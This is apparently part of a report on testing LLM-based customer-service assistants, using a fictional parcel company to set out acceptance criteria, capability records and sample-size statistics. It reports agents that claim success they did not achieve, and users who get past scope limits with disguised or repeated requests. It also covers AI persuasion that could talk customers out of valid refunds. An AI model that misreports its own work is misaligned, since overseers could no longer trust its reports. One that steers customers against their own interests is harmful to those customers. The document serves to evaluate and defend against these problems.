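Testing the finished feature is essential for checking its constraints, but it measures capability poorly. If Mistral 24B had been tested this way, its refusals of exam questions would have hidden how many it could answer. An integrator learns most by running the same tasks on the bare model and the finished feature. If the bare model solves 88% of the hard programming tasks and the feature solves 1%, the difference shows how much the company depends on its constraints.

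### What suppliers have to tell integrators

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to give companies that intend to build on it documentation that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The supplier may protect its trade secrets. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

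Annex XII sets the minimum contents. The supplier must describe:

- the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- its acceptable use policy, licence, release date and means of distribution
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- how it works with other hardware and software, and what an integrator needs to connect it
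- the type and origin of its training data, where applicable

None of the items in Annex XII of the EU AI Act is a test result. The list of intended tasks comes closest to describing capability, but a model can do many things its supplier never listed. Annex XI, which covers documents for regulators, requires evaluation results only for models with systemic risk. A supplier could therefore complete every item in Annex XII without stating how hard a programming task its model can solve. An integrator could still argue that Article 53's general duty requires more than the minimum listed in Annex XII.

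Suppliers can send this documentation to customers privately, so outsiders can't easily judge how complete it is. The public reports suggest that an integrator should ask specific questions, such as which abilities the supplier tested, how many attempts and what tools the model had, and whether the tested version had the same safeguards as the one on sale.

### Capability profiles and how much a check proves

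Results from different routes soon become hard to compare. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record them. In October 2026, their team at the software company EPAM Systems was using it to compare models for three of its own applications: a database migration tool, a chatbot that answers from documents, and an agent that handles support requests.

The method has eight steps. The team defines the application and what to measure, connects it to a shared test system, finalizes a plan, and runs it. It then checks the test for faults before attributing failures to the model, compares only results obtained under the same conditions, chooses a model, and publishes and monitors the results. The results form a *capability profile*, a list of measured abilities with the number of samples, the settings and the version of the test data. If an ability hasn't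 been measured, the team marks its result as missing and never substitutes a zero or an average.

This rule would help the parcel company more than any single score. Its profile would currently show delivery questions, with 100 samples, followed by a long list headed "not measured". A manager signing off the feature would at least see that list.

Each result also has an evidence level from L0 to L4, based on what the check could detect. The last column gives an example of each level for a rebooked parcel.

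| Level | Kind of check | What it can miss | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The system's own report | Everything | The assistant writes that it has booked Thursday |
| L1 | Inspection of the output without running it | Wrong references or meaning | The booking request has the right format |
| L2 | Running the output in its target system | Valid but wrong behaviour | The depot's software accepts the request |
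| L3 | Comparison with a reference answer | Other answers that are equally correct | The booking matches one that an employee made |
| L4 | Comparison with how the original system behaves | Inputs that nobody tried | The old web form and the assistant produce the same schedule |

The levels matter because systems overstate their success. Grynets and colleagues checked 216 pieces of migrated database code against a real Oracle database and found 108 demonstrably correct. The migration agent had accepted 114 pieces, of which 25 were wrong or impossible to verify. Among the support agent's runs that changed nothing, 0% to 55% ended with a claim of success, depending on the setup.

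Small changes to an application can also invalidate old results. One rewrite of the instructions improved the classification of requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 in another and had no effect in a third. The method therefore requires new runs for any new model, prompt or dataset, and forbids merging the old results with the new ones.

The method helps engineers choose a model for a known application, so it mostly measures abilities the application uses. A security test is planned but not yet available. To measure surplus capability, an integrator would have to add tests of abilities its feature doesn't need, with tasks that get harder until the model fails.

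### An ability no retailer would test

The abilities that belong on that list are hard to guess. Few retailers would think of testing whether their delivery assistant can change people's political opinions, but the general-purpose models on sale are very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants.

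Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points and the AI by about 12.9.

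In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

The models were commercial products such as Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and the researchers turned them into persuaders with a prompt. An integrator that builds on such a model gets the same ability to persuade, along with its French and Python skills. This could matter even to the parcel company, whose assistant has an obvious opportunity to talk customers out of refund claims. Nothing in the experiments suggests that it would try without being instructed to. But a refund test that checks only whether valid claims succeed would miss any customers the assistant had persuaded not to claim.

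In the experiments, the AI normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the length and speed of a human debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A short limit on replies might therefore unintentionally weaken an assistant's persuasive power. Among the people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

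### How fast the level rises

A capability profile goes out of date when the company changes its model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year for earlier models that did not reason before answering.

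In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Epoch had projected about 168 from the trend, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the record was at the top of that range. A year earlier, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 153. If the parcel company had always run its assistant on the leading model, the embedded model's score would have risen 21 points in that year, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

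Choosing a cheap model delays the rise in capability but doesn't stop it. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model from March 2026, scores 146, about the same as o3, which held the record eleven months earlier. A company that chooses a modest model today may still get roughly the capability that only the best models had about a year ago.

A general index cannot replace the company's own measurements. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index can indicate that an upgrade brings a large increase in capability, but the company then has to find out which abilities improved.

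### Does the level matter if the constraints hold?

An integrator might object that measuring the model's capability is unnecessary. If the assistant only ever discusses deliveries, nobody can use its other abilities, so the company should spend its effort on the constraints that keep it on that subject.

The objection holds for constraints that software enforces, such as the €50 refund limit. If the assistant could only choose among five fixed replies, customers would never see its knowledge of law or programming, and a detailed profile would be a waste of money.

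Constraints that depend on the model's behaviour fail at some rate, and people can try repeatedly. If an assistant breaks a constraint on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of success. The result then depends on how capable the model is. A weak model might produce a program that doesn't run, while a strong one might find a security hole in somebody's software.

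A company can tighten its assistant's constraints and still end up worse off if it also upgrades the model. Suppose it rewrites its prompt so that the assistant accepts 1% of requests for difficult programs instead of 2%, and at the same time replaces the weaker invented model with the stronger one. The number of working programs per 10,000 requests rises from 24 to 88, because the stronger model succeeds far more often on the requests it accepts. A team that measured only refusals would miss this increase and report that leaks had halved.

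More capable models may also follow instructions better, as the larger commercial models did in the experiments by Lei and colleagues. This is a good reason not to choose a weak model merely for safety. The company still needs to know the model's capability level, because it has to weigh fewer failures against more serious ones.

Capability and permissions together limit the harm when a constraint fails, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The company can set permissions exactly, but its estimate of capability is only a lower bound, so it should plan for the model to be somewhat more capable than it measured.

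## Acceptance criteria that cover capability and constraint

The parcel company can test for what its 100 cases miss if somebody writes the missing checks down as acceptance criteria. Each criterion needs evidence, a pass threshold and one named owner. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI agent, adds that a criterion should state which version the testers used, what population the test represents and how they handled uncertainty.

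### Seven criteria for the parcel assistant

The company has to define the assistant's scope before testers can mark an answer as out of scope. The scope includes tracking, redelivery and refunds for the customer's own parcels, but not French homework or Python scripts. Some requests are borderline, such as translating a sender's note about where to leave a parcel, or wording a complaint to the shop that sent it. Suppose the company allows the translation and excludes the complaint.

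| Criterion | Evidence | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In-scope function | 300 delivery conversations, with the results checked in the depot's schedule and the payment records | At least 285 correct, and no more than 6 refused | Head of customer service |
| 2. Capability record | Graded tasks in five subjects on the bare model, plus the supplier's published evaluations | Every subject has a measured level or the entry "not measured", for the version now installed | Lead engineer |
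| 3. Out-of-scope behaviour | 300 plain requests, 300 disguised ones, 300 mixed ones and 300 long conversations, all put to the finished feature | No plain request answered, and at most 8 failures in each of the other groups | Product manager |
| 4. Permissions | A list of every right the assistant holds, each beside the requirement that needs it | No right without a requirement | Security manager |
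| 5. Limits outside the model | A mock that requests forbidden payments, bookings and lookups | The software rejects every one | Payments manager |
| 6. Use and cost | Billing records and a test with very long sessions | The software ends a session at 20,000 tokens and alerts staff when daily spending doubles | Finance manager |
| 7. Renewed approval | A log of changes, compared with the live system | No unapproved change is live, and the approval lapses after six months | The director who signs |

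When a user asks for a new delivery date and the translation of a tenancy agreement in the same message, the assistant should handle the delivery request and decline the translation.

The company should fix these thresholds before it starts testing. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends this so that teams don't change them to suit the results. A team may still adjust a threshold afterwards, but only with documented evidence. IMDA also recommends "hard gates" for failures so serious that even a low rate is unacceptable. For the parcel company, revealing a stranger's address is one such failure, and it belongs under criterion 5, where software enforces the refusal.

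**The capability record** has no pass mark, because the company has no reason to reject a model for being good at programming. The criterion fails only if the record is missing, incomplete or about another version. If the record shows a high level of capability, the company decides what to do about the surplus rather than automatically rejecting the model.

A dated record also helps when somebody disputes what a product can do. CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports that, when asked about posts that showed Pepper writing code, Chipotle's external communications manager said the viral post was Photoshopped and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". The manager didn't answer a follow-up question about what Pepper does use. However, developers told Gizmodo that they had used Pepper for coding. A record that named the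 embedded model and included its answer to one coding request would have let Chipotle check within minutes.

**The list of permissions** should come from the credentials the assistant holds. A list based on what staff intended would have missed the extra access in PocketOS's token. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of risks, names excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as the three root causes. The parcel assistant could have all three. A web-search tool that no requirement mentions would be excessive functionality. The lookup tool would have excessive permissions if its account could read every customer's record, because it needs only the parcel whose number and postcode the customer has typed. Cancelling a delivery without asking the customer to confirm would be excessive autonomy.

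**The limits outside the model** have to cover totals as well as single actions. An assistant that paid €49 on each of 1,000 false claims would never break the €50 rule, but it would cost the company €49,000. Cuneo and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on sequences of actions and total exposure too. The parcel company could allow one refund per parcel and a total of €2,000 a day, after which an employee would have to approve each payment.

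**The cost limits** deal with misuse that ordinary monitoring can miss. Nik Kale, who works on AI security for two industry bodies, told CIO.com that a typical customer-service exchange takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a short Python program takes more than 2,000. If 5% of messages request programs at 2,000 tokens each and the rest use 250, that 5% accounts for about 30% of all tokens, although the number of conversations looks normal.

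A cap of 20,000 tokens per session is meant to stop somebody from running a coding tool through the chat for hours, though it won't stop a customer who wants one short program. The company should check the cap against the longest refund conversations in its in-scope tests, because a cap that is too low would cut off honest customers. Determined users can split their work across sessions, so the daily spending alert has to catch heavy use that stays under the cap in each session.

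**Renewed approval** depends on what has changed.

| Change | Criteria to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | All, starting with a new capability record |
| New system prompt | 1, 3 and 6 |
| New tool | 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| New data source | 1, 3 and 4 |
| New permission | 3, 4 and 5 |

Staff can immediately remove a permission or switch off a tool if they see a problem. Cuneo and colleagues likewise allow a protective response to narrow what an agent does, but require a new decision for any expansion. The six-month expiry covers changes the company never hears about, since a supplier can alter a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

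### How many out-of-scope requests to test

Let *p* be the share of out-of-scope requests that the assistant answers. The probability that it declines all *n* requests in a test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find a 95% upper bound after a test with no failures, the company looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* is about 1% for *n* = 300 and about 0.1% for *n* = 3,000. It can be approximated as 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

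Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many off-topic requests the assistant receives. Suppose it receives 4 million messages a year and 5% of them are off-topic. It would answer 2,000 of those 200,000 requests at a rate of 1%, and 200 at 0.1%. If only one message in 2,000 were off-topic, it would receive 2,000 such requests a year and answer 20 of them at 1%. A company with that little off-topic traffic would gain almost nothing from the larger test.

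A rule that permits no failures can reject a good assistant. An assistant that answers only one in 1,000 of the requests it should refuse would fail a 300-request test about 26% of the time. The company can allow a few failures if it tests more requests.

| Failures allowed | Requests needed for a bound of 1% | Requests needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
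| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

With 773 requests and three failures allowed, the same assistant passes about 99% of the time. For the harder groups in criterion 3, the company accepts a looser bound on the failure rate, just under 5%, which corresponds to 8 failures in 300 requests. A stricter threshold might exclude every available model, since even the best chatbot Liu and colleagues tested mishandled 16% of their mixed questions.

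Repeating the test makes a false pass more likely. An assistant that answers 1% of off-topic requests has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-request test. If a team runs the test with five different sets of requests and reports only the best result, that chance rises to about 22%. The product manager should therefore keep every result. After a failure, the team should fix the assistant and retest it with requests that nobody used while fixing it.

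The bound holds only for requests like those in the sample. If all 300 are plain questions in English, a result with no failures doesn't show how the model handles disguised requests or requests in Polish. Lei and colleagues found models that refused nearly all plain questions but few disguised ones. Three hundred rewordings of ten basic questions also don't count as 300 independent tests. Dividing one sample among many groups weakens the evidence for each. With 50 requests per group and no failures, the bound for each group is 5.8%, so criterion 3 uses 300 requests per group.

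IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are reasonable for finding common faults, but they give only weak evidence that faults are rare. If a test finds no faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fault rate is 9.5% with 30 prompts and 1.5% with 200.

The same guide contains a mistake that could mislead a company with stricter needs. According to a footnote, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but the formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. For rates that low, enforcing a limit in software is better than relying on tests of the model's behaviour.

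### What to do about surplus capability

Any leading general-purpose model will have abilities that a delivery chat doesn't need, so the company should agree on a rule for these surplus abilities before the test results arrive. It can estimate the yearly loss from each one by multiplying four numbers: how many people will try to use the ability, how often they get past the constraints, how often the model then succeeds, and what each success costs.

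1. Remove every permission that no requirement needs, whatever the estimate.
2. If the company would tolerate the remaining loss, the director accepts the surplus in writing.
3. If not, fix the workflow in the part of the feature where the ability could do harm, for example with a form in place of free text.
4. If customers need free text there, try a smaller model, and keep it only if the assistant still meets criteria 1 and 3.
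5. If none of this works, leave that part of the feature out.

The invented figures below show what each option costs, assuming a million delivery conversations a year and €5 for each one that ends up in the call centre.

| Option | Cost of making the change | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove permissions | A few days of an engineer's time | Small: without web search, the assistant can't explain that a storm has closed a motorway |
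| Fix the workflow | Several weeks of development | If 3% of conversations no longer fit the form, €150,000 a year in calls |
| Choose a smaller model | New prompts and a full retest | With the weaker model from the Rasch example, about 17,700 more failures and €88,000 a year in calls, less any saving on the model |
| Accept in writing | An hour of the director's time every six months | The estimated loss, plus the risk that the estimate is wrong |

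The smaller model may also be worse at keeping to its task, as the smaller commercial models were in the experiments by Lei and colleagues. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommends another kind of small model to CIO.com's readers, which covers a single subject and runs on the company's own computers. Such a model could have far less surplus capability, but Leggett calls hosting it "the most expensive way to do it".

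Under this rule, the company accepts some abilities and guards against others. It accepts translation, which does almost no harm, and programming, because the assistant can't run the code it writes and the cost limits stop anyone from using it all day. It guards against persuasion because an assistant that talks customers out of valid refund claims would harm them and could bring in the regulator. The company might not notice the problem, because fewer claims would look like an improvement. It therefore fixes the workflow so that a customer who mentions damage gets a claim form straight away, and the refund software decides the claim without input from the assistant.

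The written acceptance can be short. For programming, it might read: "The model can write programs far beyond what our customers need. In our tests, the assistant answered none of 300 plain requests for unrelated work. It cannot run code, and it can reach only the systems on the attached list. We accept this until June 30, 2027." The director signs it, and whoever is director when it expires has to decide again.

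### What existing proposals cover

No published proposal contains all seven criteria, but a company can assemble most of them from three.

| Criterion | AI-GRACE | OWASP on excessive agency | Singapore's Starter Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope function | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability record | No | No | No |
| Out-of-scope behaviour | Partly: written exclusions and scope limits | No | Yes, with a test method |
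| Permissions | Yes | Yes | Partly: tests for leaked data |
| Limits outside the model | Yes | Yes, for high-impact actions | Partly: tests of filters |
| Use and cost limits | Yes | No, but the same list has a separate entry | No |
| Renewed approval | Yes | No | Yes, as retesting |

AI-GRACE is the most complete. Its central document is an operating envelope, which lists what an agent may and may not do, which accounts, data and tools it may use, how much it may spend, when it must hand over to a person, and what ends its permission to act. Cuneo and colleagues also grade the agent's independence for each approved action, from level 0, where it only retrieves and presents information, to level 4, where it coordinates broad tasks under supervision. The parcel assistant's tracking would be at level 0, and small refunds it pays without asking anyone would be at level 3.

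The worked example is an assistant for a fictional bank that explains bills and arranges payments. The customer approves each payment, and the approval covers one payee and one amount. If either changes afterwards, the payment software must reject the transaction. The bank's existing payment service has a good record, but the method doesn't count that record in the new assistant's favour, and marks the connection between the two as "not yet demonstrated". The bank authorises engineering and evaluation, but not yet release.

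AI-GRACE often uses the word "capability", but mostly to mean what the organisation can do, such as testing an agent or restricting its access. A bank could complete every step without finding out whether its bill assistant can write malicious software. Cuneo and colleagues state that nobody has yet validated the method in practice, and they propose comparing it with established practice on matched cases.

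OWASP's entry is narrower and easier to apply. OWASP tells developers to give a model only the extensions it needs, and to limit each extension to the necessary functions. Its definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of why the model malfunctioned, so developers don't have to predict whether the cause will be an attack, a badly worded prompt or a weak model. These limits suit surplus capability well, because the assistant can't use a permission it lacks, whatever unmeasured abilities it has.

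SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of the list, and unbounded consumption, or uncontrolled use at the operator's expense, ranks sixth. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security company Zenity, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that this edition is the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity supports the project, so its praise is unsurprising. The incident data show that excess access causes trouble, but they can't show how much trouble the recommended limits prevent.

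Singapore's IMDA guidance has the best method for criterion 3. It tells testers to collect irrelevant questions that users might type and check that the application declines or gives a standard reply, then to probe the boundary with requests that sound relevant, such as asking a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel or cancel somebody else's ticket. To separate the model's effect from that of its safeguards, IMDA recommends switching off one component at a time and comparing the results. The parcel company could do the same to find out how much of its refusal rate depends on the system prompt.

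IMDA includes these tests under inaccuracy because it reasons that an application is more likely to be wrong outside its field. But an application that answered the French homework correctly would still fail, so the tests check scope regardless of why IMDA included them. The kit leaves tests of agents to future work. Singapore has a separate framework for agents, to which real-world case studies were added in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

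Companies have tried parts of this approach. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, because most existing work tested the models and not the finished applications. One of those firms, Advai, attacked a WhatsApp fact-checking service with 386 human-written prompts and public test sets. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a separate exercise in which the testing firm examined Singapore Airlines' search assistant, mainly for factual accuracy.

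Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, may be the closest thing to criterion 3 now in use. Its 1,600 prompts are designed to draw unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers out of a chatbot, on subjects that include politics and specialised advice. The default threshold is 95% safe answers, so a chatbot can give 80 unsafe ones and pass, though IMDA says a single failure on a high-stakes subject calls for investigation. These trials show that outside testers can run such tests on real products, but not whether the tested products went on to cause fewer problems.

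A fourth proposal is to have outsiders do the checking. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process for examining both a system and how an organisation built it. The process has four parts: a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone from managers to affected members of the public, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the final report. The responsibility table would help the parcel company most, because it would expose any criterion without an owner.

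Kim and colleagues applied the process to two real systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the process is usable and uncovers problems specific to a system, but call for larger and longer studies. Neither system was a customer chat assistant, so nobody has yet shown how well the process would detect one that answers any question.

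### The cost for a small company

A parcel company with a million conversations a year can afford all this. A florist with a chat box may object that it can't.

The computing is cheap, at about $600 in total. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, the 900 single requests in criterion 3 would cost about $30 if each used 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, and the 300 long conversations might add $150. The other $420 is for the five graded subjects.

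People's time costs more. Reading the answers would take roughly 15 hours, at 20 seconds per single reply and two minutes per conversation, and somebody has to write the requests first. The company can avoid much of the reading by giving the assistant one fixed sentence for declining, which a simple program can match exactly. IMDA recommends this check when any other reply would be a failure. For teams with few resources, it also suggests testing a well-chosen subset, or running the full set once and repeating only the doubtful cases.

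The florist can cut the work further to match the risk. Suppose 500 people a year ask its assistant something off-topic. If the assistant answers none of 50 plain off-topic requests in testing, the upper bound is about 29 off-topic answers a year, which is probably fine. If the assistant has no tools, the list of permissions is empty and there are no payments to limit. A menu of six buttons would remove most of the remaining tests.

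Lack of skill is a stronger objection than lack of money. Few florists know how to elicit a model's best performance or read an access token. Kim and colleagues say the same of organisations in general, and argue for standard procedures and trained assessors like those in accounting. Until those exist, a small company will depend on whoever sells it the assistant.

### Lost helpfulness

Strict limits can make an assistant worse at its job. For example, an assistant trained to avoid medical subjects might refuse to say whether a parcel of insulin will survive a night in a hot van, even though the customer is asking about a delivery. Mistral 24B had this fault in experiments by Lei and colleagues.

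Criterion 1 guards against this by limiting refusals to 6 in 300. The company has to test the same version against both criteria, since a team could otherwise pass one with a permissive prompt and the other with a strict one. The two aims are compatible for at least some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

Other safeguards have similar side effects. Gary Longsine of the security firm Intrinsic Security told CIO.com that a second model that screens each message adds cost and may add a delay, though running it alongside the main model would reduce the delay. A limit on the length of answers can block a complicated but legitimate question. Limits on permissions have the fewest side effects, because a customer with a lost parcel doesn't need the assistant to read strangers' records.

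### Is off-topic help harmless, or even good for business?

*This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a Computerworld column published the day after CIO.com's report, argues that companies should consider ignoring people who use their chatbots for free coding. Such requests may be rare and cheap, every remedy has drawbacks, and good service may bring in enough business to pay for the tokens. In the column's main example, a diner with a reservation for 12 pastes everyone's dietary needs into a restaurant's chatbot and asks it to recommend dishes. A correct answer would use many tokens but might win "customers for life".

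The diner's request is in scope, however, and a restaurant that tested for it under criterion 1 would want the assistant to answer well. The example is a good argument against tight limits on length, but it doesn't show that a restaurant gains anything when its assistant writes Python. The column has no figures on customers won through unrelated help, and describes the trade-off only as "worth considering".

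On cost, the column is mostly right. Even if the parcel assistant answered all 200,000 off-topic requests with 2,000 tokens each, at Fable 5.2's output price, the bill would be $16,000 a year. If it answered 1% of them, the bill would be $160. Analysts quoted by CIO.com disagree about how serious the problem is. Nader Henein of Gartner doubts that it will cost too much, because most large organisations have flat-rate contracts or run their own models. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research warns that 5% to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of spending.

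Both could be right, since a quarter of a small bill is small. The bill grows when people connect software to the chat. If 100 programmers each sent 5 million tokens a day through the parcel assistant, the company would pay about $4,000 a day at the input price alone. Criterion 6 would address that even if the company dropped criterion 3.

Apart from cost, the harm an assistant can do depends on what it can access. CX Foundation called the Chipotle episode a minor embarrassment, and thought such a failure becomes a serious trust issue only if it involves pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. The parcel assistant handles refunds and personal data. Its off-topic poems are harmless, but they are a warning because, as Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group told CIO.com, somebody who gets free code from a company's chatbot may ask what else it will do.

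A company may therefore reasonably decide to accept off-topic help. A supermarket, for example, might welcome its assistant writing out a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, as Amazon's did for some people. It should then put recipes in the written scope, set a loose threshold for criterion 3, and keep criteria 4 to 6 strict. The column's argument doesn't support leaving off-topic help unmeasured, because a company can't judge the trade-off without knowing how often such help occurs.

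### Should the supplier bear the duty?

Integrators can argue that the developer of a model should do this work. The developer built the abilities, employs specialists in measuring them, and could test once for thousands of customers. An integrator who rents a model can't inspect it, and even the EU's minimum list of documents for integrators doesn't require test results.

The argument is largely right for criterion 2, because a parcel company should not have to run experiments to find out how good a model is at finding security holes. It fails for most of the other criteria, because the model's developer doesn't know what the product is for. For example, the developer can't test whether a delivery assistant declines French homework when another customer is using the same model to teach French. Cuneo and colleagues likewise hold that evaluating the model alone can't justify a deployment.

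Gogia blames companies that deploy a general-purpose system and label it customer service. That is too harsh on a florist who bought a finished chatbot from a firm like Sierra. Here the seller writes much of the prompt and runs the filters, so it is better placed to meet criteria 3 and 5. The buyer still has to define the scope and decide which records the assistant may access.

The contract can divide this work between the seller and the buyer. The seller would provide the capability record and the out-of-scope results, give notice before changing the model or the prompt, and offer access rights narrow enough to match the buyer's list. The buyer would try a few dozen requests of its own before paying. The buyer should find out before signing whether the seller will say which model version is running, because it can't meet criterion 2 or 7 without that information.
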